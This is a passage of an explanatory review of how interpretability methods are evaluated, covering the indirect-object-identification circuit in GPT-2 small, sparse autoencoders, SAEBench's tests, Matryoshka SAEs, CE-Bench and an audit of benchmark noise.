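# Benchmarks and quantitative evaluation in interpretability research since 2024

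## What are interpretability methods, and how were they judged before shared benchmarks?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Mechanistic interpretability, one branch of the field, explains a network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the ideal explanation as a complete specification of the computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Such explanations are needed because engineers design the training procedure but don't write the rules the network learns, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

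Until about 2024, interpretability research advanced mainly through case studies, and researchers chose their own measures of success for each one. Since then they have built benchmarks, shared tests that score competing methods on the same task. The scores mean little without some understanding of the methods, so this section describes the methods first.

### One sentence inside a small model

GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", as most people would. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" measures how strongly the model prefers the right name. Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) because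 Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

The task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which uses a drink instead of an apple in its example sentence. Across 100,000 such sentences, the paper reports an average logit difference of 3.56. Logit differences are log odds, so this means odds of roughly 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers between the tokens and the logits. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector of 768 numbers called the *activation*. Each layer takes the activations as input and adds to them. Part of what it adds comes from its 12 attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and copies information from those with the most weight.

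A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. At the second "John", one plausible feature is "this name has occurred before". The larger the activation's component in that direction, the more strongly the network represents the repetition. Most of the tools below assume that features are directions, but this is a hypothesis.

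### Tools for reading and changing activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property of the input. In the running example, they would collect activations $x$ at the second name from thousands of sentences, half with a repeated name and half with a new one. They would then fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for the repeats. If the probe works on sentences outside its training data, the activations at that layer contain information about whether the name is repeated, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

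A probe also requires someone to know in advance which property to look for. The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to get a list of features without naming them first. Single neurons make a poor list, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set. Its first half, the encoder, computes

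$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*. There are usually many times more latents than numbers in $x$, and on any one token nearly all of them should be zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one latent's direction. In the classic version, training minimises

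$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises every active latent. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active, which makes the result easier to read but a worse copy of the activation. Lowering it improves the copy but produces a sum of hundreds of directions that nobody can make sense of. Some later designs fix the number of active latents instead of using a penalty, but they face the same trade-off. The training objective therefore yields a curve of possible SAEs with no single best point. People want each latent to stand for something recognisable, such as "repeated name", and to be inactive otherwise, but neither term measures this. Researchers hoped that sparsity would bring it about. According to Barez and colleagues, the idea descends from decades of work on sparse coding. By mid-2024, researchers had applied it to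 models with billions of parameters.

*Steering* changes the model's output by altering its activations while it runs. The simplest way is to add a multiple of a direction $v$, so that $x$ becomes $x + \alpha v$. The direction may come from a probe, an SAE's decoder or the difference between two average activations. Adding a suitable $v$ at the last token should make the model finish the sentence with "John", but the model may produce nonsense if $\alpha$ is too large.

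Researchers test causal claims with *ablation*, in which they replace a component's activation with something uninformative and measure how far the logit difference falls. Zero is the obvious replacement, but it is arbitrary, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average output as a constant. They instead used the component's average activation over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Bob gave an apple to". This keeps the grammatical information but removes the information about which name is repeated. Researchers can also take the replacement from a single contrasting sentence, which makes the ablation a *counterfactual intervention*, also called activation patching. Results for the same component can depend on the replacement. For example,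 a head that writes the same constant on every sentence will look important under zero ablation but not under mean ablation.

A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular behaviour. They run it by itself by ablating everything outside it. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation, here the circuit, reproduces the whole model's behaviour under such an intervention.

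### The case study and its home-made measures

The earliest work of this kind consisted largely of inspecting networks by hand. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in the mid-2010s went through the neurons of language networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, line lengths or brackets. The later IOI study is much more rigorous, but it too required a great deal of patient analysis to study one behaviour in one model.

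Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. For each head, they swapped in its output from a three-name sentence, only along the paths that lead directly to the logits, and recorded the drop in the logit difference. The three late heads that stood out put most of their attention on "Mary" and copy whatever they attend to, so the team named them name movers. Repeating the procedure one step further back, they found four heads that turn the name movers' attention away from "John", and one step before that, heads that detect that "John" has already appeared. Together, these heads implement a simple algorithm that finds the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the one that is left.

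The best argument for this way of working is the surprises it produced. When the team knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The team also found heads that consistently make the right answer less likely. A score fixed in advance would not have led anyone to look for either effect. The team compares such narrow studies to work on model organisms in biology, where detailed knowledge of one species is useful well beyond it, which seems a fair defence.

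Their measures are harder to build on. Faithfulness is the gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$, where $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the whole model and $F(C)$ is that of the 26-head circuit. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. A cruder circuit, which the team assembled as a baseline, had a gap of 0.1, so it did at least as well on faithfulness alone.

The team had foreseen something like this and added a second criterion, completeness. If one removes the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model, the two should still behave alike:

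$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C.$$

On this test, the careful circuit did better than the crude one when the team drew $K$ at random or removed a whole class of heads. When the team searched greedily for the worst $K$, the two circuits did about equally badly, and the paper reports differences of up to 3.09, compared with a full logit difference of 3.56. A third criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to contribute something. Every head did, though some contributed only 1%.

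They also used what they had learned to design inputs that should confuse the model. If the model works by detecting duplicate names, a second mention of Mary should mislead it. Adding a sentence about Mary in the middle made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, while adding one about John had no such effect. They concede that somebody could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

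If another team had studied a different behaviour, with its own sentences and its own kind of ablation, and reported a circuit that recovers 90%, we could not tell whether that was better than 87%. Even results for the same task in the same model may not be comparable. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of IOI prompts right and calls that the expected range, while Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Probably either the two count different things as success (beating one rival name is easier than beating every other token) or the prompts differ, and in either case the figures should not be compared directly. In case studies, the same people also propose and test an explanation, so a reader cannot see how many other tests they might have run.

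### Early demands for measurement

Complaints about this are older than the IOI study. In 2017 there was little agreement on what interpretability meant, and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that evaluation mostly rested on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They described three alternatives, from most to least expensive. The first gives an explanation to real users doing real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, and tests whether they do it better. The second gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. The third involves no people and scores a *proxy metric*, an easily computed measure, such as sparsity, that stands in for the quality one cares about. They thought proxies most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question,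 and they listed as an open problem which proxies suit which applications. They also called for shared repositories of real-world problems on which researchers could compare methods.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed how misleading it can be to judge interpretability methods by eye. Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an image mattered for a classifier's decision, and the paper tested whether they depend on the classifier. One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. The other trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them. In both cases, a map that explains what a network has learned should differ a lot from the map for a properly trained network. Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp pictures,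 gave the same maps for a randomised network as for a working one. Its output looked much like that of an edge detector, which involves no training and no model.

In that study, the outline of a bird stayed visible in some methods' maps after the team had randomised several blocks of the network. A rank correlation that ignored the sign of each pixel's value also showed little change, but when the signs were kept, the correlation dropped to zero almost at once. The conclusion drawn from the same maps therefore depended on whether the score used absolute values.

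*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) re-examined the sanity checks themselves. It showed that the results of the weight-randomisation test depend on the data used, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. It also identified the underlying problem, that nobody knows what the correct saliency map is. The field lacked *ground truth*, meaning a correct explanation to score against.

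Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, judged interpretability research by its usefulness. In February 2023 he began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, twelve blog posts on the gap between the many interpretability papers and the few engineering applications. He asked whether tools meant to make AI systems safe should be helping with real problems by now. The second post, *EIS II*, imagines a brilliant researcher who studies an image classifier that makes racist errors. She identifies the neurons involved and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. This is excellent work as a case study, but an engineer would judge it by whether the classifier still makes the errors. Casper had also helped to build a benchmark on this principle, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). Researchers plant a trojan, a hidden flaw, in a network, so they know the right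 answer when they test whether interpretability tools can find it.

### What a benchmark consists of

Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, describes a challenge as having a shared public dataset, a prescribed numerical measure of performance on a task, a set of competitors and a public leaderboard. Competitors may use the training part of the data however they like, and the organisers score them on the test part. Organisers of competitions often keep a test set hidden because the statistical guarantees no longer hold once people reuse test data, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). A challenge should also include *baselines*, simple or random methods that a new method must beat for its score to be meaningful.

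To turn the Mary-and-John study into a benchmark, organisers would have to fix every choice that Wang and colleagues were free to make. Every team would use the same sentences, the same contrasting sentences for the ablations and the same formula for faithfulness, at the same circuit size. The organisers would also hold some sentences back and score a random circuit for comparison. Readers would learn much less about GPT-2 from the benchmark than from the original paper, but a faithfulness score of 90% would then be better than one of 87%, because both would be measured the same way.

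Donoho explains why fields accept that bargain. He recalls that decades ago a data analysis challenge could have "understanding" the data as its goal, which is close to the spirit of the interpretability case study. In the mid-1980s, researchers in language processing and biometrics turned to challenges where a predefined metric automatically determined the winner, an approach he calls radical in both its clarity and its narrowness. Participants could quickly change something, submit it and try again. He thinks this loop drives the rapid progress of machine learning when combined with open data and open code, which let anyone rerun and modify a rival's work within minutes. He is an advocate, and his case is mostly historical. The fields that moved fastest also received enormous sums of money, as he acknowledges, so it is hard to know how much the leaderboards contributed.

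In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Moritz Hardt, one of Adebayo's co-authors, accepts nearly every standard complaint about benchmarks, including that they invite gaming, but concludes that they worked. He argues that model rankings largely carry over from one image dataset to another, even when researchers built the second to be as unlike the first as possible, although accuracy figures do not. Rankings are less stable when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can then change the order at the top.

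Image classification had one large advantage, though. People can look at a photograph and say which dog it shows. Nobody has an answer sheet for what the heads of GPT-2 do with Mary and John, so the designers of interpretability benchmarks have had to find substitutes for one. The main steps so far:

- **2023:** Casper calls for engineering tests and presents a benchmark with planted trojans.
- **Mid-2024:** SAEs reach models with billions of parameters.
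- **2024:** InterpBench supplies small networks whose circuits its makers know in advance.
- **2025:** AxBench compares steering and concept detection methods with simple baselines.
- **2025:** SAEBench scores SAEs on a suite of tests beyond reconstruction and sparsity.
- **2025:** The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) opens public leaderboards, with IOI among its tasks.
- **2026:** Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims.

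## How does SAEBench score a sparse autoencoder?

An SAE should break an activation down into the features that the language model uses, but nobody has a list of those features to check against. Researchers therefore mostly judged new SAEs by the two quantities that training trades off, reconstruction error and sparsity. The usual measure of sparsity is *L0*, the average number of latents active on a token. A new design counted as progress if it had lower reconstruction error at the same L0.

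*SAEBench* (2025), by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, points out a flaw in judging SAEs only by reconstruction and sparsity. An SAE with infinitely many latents could in theory give every activation its own latent. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, but explain nothing. *SAEBench* therefore uses eight evaluations of properties that SAE users care about. It scores each one separately and doesn't average the scores, because any weights would be arbitrary and different users need different things from an SAE.

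### Reconstruction and readable latents

The first evaluation keeps the old measures. Besides L0, it includes *loss recovered*, which measures how well the language model still works when the SAE's reconstruction takes the place of the real activation at one layer. Let $H_{orig}$ be the model's normal loss (its average error in predicting the next token), $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ its loss when zeros replace the activation. The score is

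$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0},$$

which is 1 if the reconstruction does no harm and 0 if it is as bad as zeros. Suppose the three losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 12 (invented numbers). The score is then 8.8/9, or about 0.98. An extra loss of 0.2 would be a serious setback for a language model, but it hardly registers here because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage.

*Automated interpretation* tests whether a short description can predict when a latent is active. For each of 1,000 latents, a language model (GPT-4o mini) receives passages that activate the latent and writes a description. It then receives only the description and 14 unmarked passages, four that activate the latent and ten chosen at random, and predicts which ones activate it. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. Because most latents are inactive on most text, answering "inactive" every time would score about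 0.7, so a score at that level is little evidence that the description is good. According to Karvonen and colleagues, earlier work found that such judgments correlate with human ones, but the method has often distinguished poorly between SAE designs.

### Matching latents with known concepts

*k-sparse probing* tests whether a few latents match a labelled concept, such as a person's profession in a short biography. The code runs the biographies through the model and the SAE, and averages each latent's activation over the tokens of each text. It then picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between, say, nurses and everyone else, and trains a probe on only those $k$ averages. The score is the probe's accuracy on new texts. High accuracy with $k = 1$ suggests that the SAE learned a latent for nurses without being trained on the profession labels.

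The original version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. As a baseline, the team applied the same procedure to single entries of the raw activation instead of latents and got an accuracy of 0.65. All the SAEs did significantly better, but their scores fell within a narrow range, so the test doesn't distinguish well between them.

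SAEBench later gained a second version of this test, called sae-probes, with 113 datasets collected for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). That paper tested whether probes on SAE latents beat ordinary probes and found that on the whole they did not. The tasks are more varied and often harder, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence implies another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. sae-probes uses only the last token of each text instead of averaging over tokens, and it tunes the probe's penalty on large weights by cross-validation. Each of the 113 datasets yields one task, while the original five yield 35 in total, so the new version has about three times as many tasks.

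*Feature absorption* is a fault that sparsity encourages. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Because "short" starts with S, the SAE can use one fewer active latent on that word by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general latent inactive. The general latent may then be active on 95% of words that start with S but miss an arbitrary 5%, and nobody could predict these exceptions from its description.

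To measure this, the code trains an ordinary probe for each first letter on the model's own activations, and treats the probe's direction as the true feature. It uses sparse probing to find the SAE's main latent for that letter. If a second latent clearly improves the classification, it counts as a main latent too, so that a concept split between two latents doesn't pass for an absorbed one. For each test token that the ordinary probe classifies correctly, the code then adds up what the main latents and the other latents contribute along the probe's direction:

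$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{others}}{\text{others} + \text{main}}.$$

If the "starts with S" latent contributes 1 unit and the "short" latent contributes 3 (again invented), the absorption for that token is 0.75. A token scores 0 if the main latents account for the whole S component of the activation. The SAE's absorption is the average over tokens. The paper's charts plot one minus this average, so that higher is better, as in the other tests.

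### Separating one concept from another

The remaining four evaluations alter latents and measure what else changes. In *spurious correlation removal* (SCR), the team starts with a deliberately biased probe. It learns to tell professors from nurses on a set of biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so it picks up gender along with profession. The code finds the latents that matter most to a separate gender probe and sets them to zero. If those latents carry gender and little else, the biased probe should now do better on a balanced set, which also has female professors and male nurses. The score is

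$$S_{SCR} = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}},$$

where $A_{base}$ is the biased probe's accuracy on the balanced set, $A_{abl}$ its accuracy after the ablation, and $A_{oracle}$ the accuracy of a probe that learned profession from unbiased data. A score of 0.5 means that the ablation closed half of the gap. The test covers four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, where the unwanted signal is whether the review is positive. It automates an earlier method, SHIFT, in which a person read descriptions of the latents and chose which to remove. The team tries between 5 and 500 latents and reports mainly on 20, about as many as a person could reasonably inspect.

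*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) extends the idea to data without a built-in bias. The code trains one probe per class, finds the latents that matter most to each probe, removes one class's latents at a time and records how much accuracy every probe loses. The real test uses five professions and five product categories. Here is an invented example with three professions, where each number is a loss of accuracy in percentage points:

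| Latents removed | Accountant probe | Dentist probe | Filmmaker probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 30 | 7 | 1 |
| Dentist | 5 | 24 | 2 |
| Filmmaker | 2 | 1 | 18 |

Removing a class's own latents costs its probe 30, 24 and 18 points, an average of 24. The six other entries average 3. The TPP score is the difference, 21 points or 0.21. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the accuracies the other way round, which would make this −0.21, but the published scores are positive.)

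A low score can have two different causes. If accountants and dentists share latents, removing one group's latents lowers the accuracy of both probes, and the average drops in accuracy might be 24 and 16 points. If the SAE has spread "accountant" over hundreds of latents, removing 20 of them has little effect on any probe, and the average drops might be 9 and 1 points. Both SAEs would score 0.08. Karvonen and colleagues chose to set latents to zero so that the second case would score low, because steering strongly with one or two latents can change a model's behaviour even when most of the concept is elsewhere. Chanin (2026) later audited the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advised against using SCR or TPP.

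*RAVEL*, which the team adapted from an existing benchmark, tests whether an SAE's latents can be used to change one fact in the language model's output without changing others. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The code encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies some of Tokyo's latents to Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the model. A mask trained on 7,000 examples determines which latents to copy. The *cause* score is the rate at which the intended attribute changes, the *isolation* score is the rate at which the others stay the same, and the final score is the average of the two. A mask that copied nothing would score about 0.5, because it would have no effect and near-perfect isolation. A method that learns its own directions instead of using an SAE's latents reached 0.87, which the team treats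 as a practical ceiling.

The last evaluation is *unlearning*, the removal of dangerous knowledge. The code selects latents that are often active on a collection of biology texts and rarely active on Wikipedia text, and sets them to a large negative value whenever they become active. The model then answers multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology (from the WMDP-bio test) and about harmless subjects such as geography and US history. The code counts only questions that the unaltered model reliably gets right. It tries 16 settings for the number of latents, the size of the negative value and the limit on Wikipedia activity, keeps those that leave accuracy on the harmless questions above 99%, and reports the lowest accuracy on the dangerous ones. A good result should mean that the SAE has latents specific to the unwanted knowledge. The evidence is limited, though, because Gemma-2-2B,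 the main model in the study, did well enough on only one existing unlearning test for the measurement to be meaningful.

### What the comparison found

The team trained over 200 SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The SAEs covered seven designs and three sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents), with L0 values from 20 to 1,000. The activations came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 26 layers, and from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, which is less than a tenth as large.

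One of the seven designs was the classic ReLU SAE. Five others mainly aimed at better reconstruction: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-anneal. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each token, BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. The seventh, Matryoshka, trains several SAEs nested inside each other.

At L0 values below 100, the designs ranked from best to worst on reconstruction were BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. The classic ReLU design also came last on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, but otherwise the reconstruction ranking was a poor guide to the other scores. P-anneal consistently beat Gated on absorption despite its worse reconstruction, and the ReLU SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing scores of all. On the project's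 web page, also called *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024, updated 2025) add that the five reconstruction-focused designs were often hard to tell apart on the rest of the suite. Much of the progress reported in the previous year therefore did not clearly show up in these tests.

Matryoshka was only fifth on reconstruction, but it came out ahead on most of the tests that involve concepts. These are its results with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, in the usual range of L0:

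| Evaluation | Matryoshka's result |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Behind TopK and BatchTopK |
| Automated interpretation | About level with BatchTopK |
| Sparse probing | Best or close to it |
| Absorption | Best |
| SCR | Best |
| TPP | Best |
| RAVEL | Best |
| Unlearning | No reported lead |

SAEBench reports a margin of 30–40% on SCR and absorption. Increasing SAE size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretation for every design, but absorption got worse, and SCR scores fell for most designs. Matryoshka's absorption worsened only slightly, and its SCR scores generally rose.

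Matryoshka's win warrants caution. Its advantage often disappears at L0 values above 200, and it has no advantage on SCR in Pythia-160M. Adam Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for Matryoshka comes largely from one layer of one model. Karvonen and Neel Nanda helped develop both SAEBench and the Matryoshka SAE. SAEBench does show where Matryoshka loses, but a comparison by an unconnected team would be more convincing.

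In SAEBench's first release, in December 2024, classic ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs. After the team improved how it trained them, they had the most. The team believes that many latents in the earlier versions were dead (never active on any input), which made absorption look low. The original result therefore probably reflected how well the SAEs were trained rather than their design.

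The team also trained SAEs on a Pythia-1B model with random weights, a test similar to one Adebayo and colleagues had run on saliency maps. SAEs from the properly trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, and slightly better on automated interpretation, but SAEs from the random model scored higher on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because probes on a random model start from a lower accuracy and TPP is suited to comparing SAEs on the same model. The result is still awkward, since a randomly initialised network has no learned concepts to separate.

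### Why nesting helps

An ordinary SAE with room for many latents saves on active ones by turning general concepts into special cases. Matryoshka training removes much of the incentive. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and require the first 2,048 to rebuild the activation by themselves. The first 6,144 must also do so, then the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors:

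$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \| x - \hat{x}_m \|^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents (they also add a standard auxiliary term). Suppose an early latent stands for female names and a late one for the name "Lily". In an ordinary SAE, the general latent can stay silent on "Lily" because the specific one covers for it. In a Matryoshka SAE, the "Lily" latent isn't available to the smallest reconstructions, so they get worse if the general latent is silent. The general latent has to stay active, and the late latent is free to add the details.

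The "Lily" case comes from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that was active on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was not active on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for both names and a general one that was still active on them.

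On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka needed an average of one latent for each first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. But Matryoshka explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. Another experiment supports the idea that the nested losses cause both the lower absorption and the worse reconstruction. When the team gave less weight to the small reconstructions, the language model's loss with the reconstructed activations improved to about BatchTopK's level, but absorption and SCR got worse.

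Bussmann and colleagues set out to solve absorption, so a good absorption score is more a check that their method works than a sign of general quality. RAVEL and sparse probing are better evidence of quality, since neither depends directly on having general and specific latents side by side. The paper's appendix also reports tests on models that play chess and Othello, where the features of the board are known. Matryoshka SAEs recovered those features about as well as other designs at low L0 and somewhat worse at high L0. The team attributes the drop at high L0 to the small size of the chess model and focuses on Gemma because it is closer to the models people care about. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also doesn't guarantee that another training run will find the same features.

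### Running the tests

The results are on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAEs, where visitors can plot any score for the 200-odd SAEs and filter them by design, size and sparsity. The site still has the December 2024 results alongside the corrected ones from 2025. There is no overall ranking because the team refused to combine the scores.

Outsiders run the evaluations themselves. According to the project's documentation, *SAE Bench*, the code accepts any SAE that can encode and decode an activation, and all the tests fit on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. One SAE with 16,000 latents takes about 115 minutes, after 177 minutes of preparation that later SAEs can reuse. The automated interpretation test also requires a paid OpenAI account, and the unlearning test requires permission to use the biology data. The team provides its own SAEs with their scores as baselines,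 along with the training scripts, so that newcomers can change one thing and compare the results fairly. It strongly recommends training several SAEs with L0 values between 20 and 200, because many of the scores depend on sparsity and a researcher who makes only one comparison could mistake the effect of a change in L0 for a better design. Researchers can also contribute new evaluations to the code. A separate package, *SAE Probes Benchmark*, provides the 113 probing datasets on their own.

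All of this makes SAEBench quick to use. But unlike the classic challenge that Donoho describes, it has no organiser who holds back a test set, because the data are public and people score their own SAEs.

### CE-Bench: scoring without a language model as judge

Automated interpretation depends on a commercial language model whose answers can vary from run to run. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) replaces the model with a calculation on pairs of contrasting stories. GPT-4.1 wrote five pairs about each of 1,000 familiar subjects. One pair contrasts an immensely powerful computer with a device that can't add two numbers.

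For each pair, the code averages every latent's activation over each story, which gives two vectors, $V_1$ and $V_2$. The *contrastive score* is the largest entry of $|V_1 - V_2|$, after a rescaling meant to make latents comparable. It should be high if some latent captures the difference between the stories. The *independence score* is the largest entry of $|(V_1 + V_2) - I_{avg}|$, where $I_{avg}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all 5,000 pairs. It should be high if some latent responds to this subject in particular. The final score is

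$$\text{contrastive} + \text{independence} - 0.25 \times \text{sparsity},$$

where "sparsity" is higher for SAEs with more active latents, so that the last term is a penalty.

On 48 SAEs that already had automated interpretation scores from SAEBench, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.71 and agreed on which SAE was better in 77% of pairs. Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement on those same SAEs. Without the sparsity term, the correlation was 0.55. Tuning a single weight probably doesn't inflate the result by much, but automated interpretation scores are themselves a proxy, so agreement with them can't show that either score measures what people would find interpretable.

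Taking the largest entry is also a questionable way to judge a whole SAE, because an SAE with one sharply responsive latent for each story pair could score well even if most of its other latents were meaningless. Gulko and colleagues tried averaging over all latents instead, but the results agreed less with SAEBench. They left out Matryoshka SAEs because they had no SAEBench interpretability scores for them, so their comparison doesn't test SAEBench's most striking result. They suggest using CE-Bench as a lightweight filter during development and combining it with other metrics in any final evaluation.

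## Can sparse autoencoder benchmark scores be trusted?

SAEBench's results show which SAE scored higher on each test, but not whether it would win again on a rerun or whether it is the better SAE. In May 2026 Chanin, a SAEBench co-author, published an audit of six of its tests: sparse probing, sae-probes, TPP, SCR, automated interpretation and RAVEL. He left out absorption because it diagnoses one fault, and unlearning because it requires chat models. He reran the tests on an unchanged SAE, tracked the scores of other SAEs through training, and compared scores with the right answer on artificial data.

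### Running the same test again

The tests involve random choices, such as which 1,000 latents a language model describes. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so if the score changes when only the seed changes, the difference is due to chance. Chanin ran each test with five seeds on one SAE with 65,000 latents, from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection for Gemma-2-2B.

From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores he worked out how far apart two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the gap is unlikely to be luck. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so he used the t-distribution, which allows for that, at the usual 95% level:

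$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s .$$

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
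| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL, cause score only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

If a new SAE beats an old one by 0.02 on sparse probing with k = 1, the improvement could easily be noise, because only gaps above 0.035 are reliable. On sae-probes with k = 1, a gap of 0.02 is five times the smallest reliable one. Chanin attributes this difference between the benchmarks mainly to sae-probes' larger number of datasets and its method of tuning probes.

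TPP is hardly usable with 10 latents removed. The average score was 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference between two scores (about 0.04) is larger than the average score. RAVEL's cause and isolation scores are both noisy, but their average barely changes from seed to seed, apparently because a seed that raises one lowers the other by almost the same amount.

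These thresholds come from one SAE, and the standard deviations differed by up to a factor of two on three others that Chanin tried. The thresholds still allow a rough check of earlier results. For example, the 30–40% lead of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR is probably not evaluation noise. The SAE used to set the thresholds scored 0.26 with 20 latents removed, so a 30% lead would be about 0.08, well above the smallest reliable gap of about 0.03.

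### Following scores through training

An SAE should improve as it trains, and a good test should show this. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at regular intervals. Scores for reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing and automated interpretation rose, as did RAVEL's combined score. But TPP and SCR scores with 500 latents removed fell as training went on, as if the SAEs were getting worse.

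As training continued, TPP fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were removed, and rose for all four when 10 or fewer were removed. SCR fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs even with 10 latents removed, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, by 0.065 and 0.033 points per billion tokens. With 20 removed, the setting that Karvonen and colleagues mainly report, they lost 0.065 and 0.070, while the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50 gained 0.008. The size of Matryoshka's lead on SCR therefore depends partly on how long the SAEs are trained.

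A test isn't necessarily bad because its score falls during training. The SAE might be spreading a concept over more and more specialised latents, so that removing ten of them really does remove less of the concept. Ruling this out requires knowing the right answer, which Chanin's artificial data provide.

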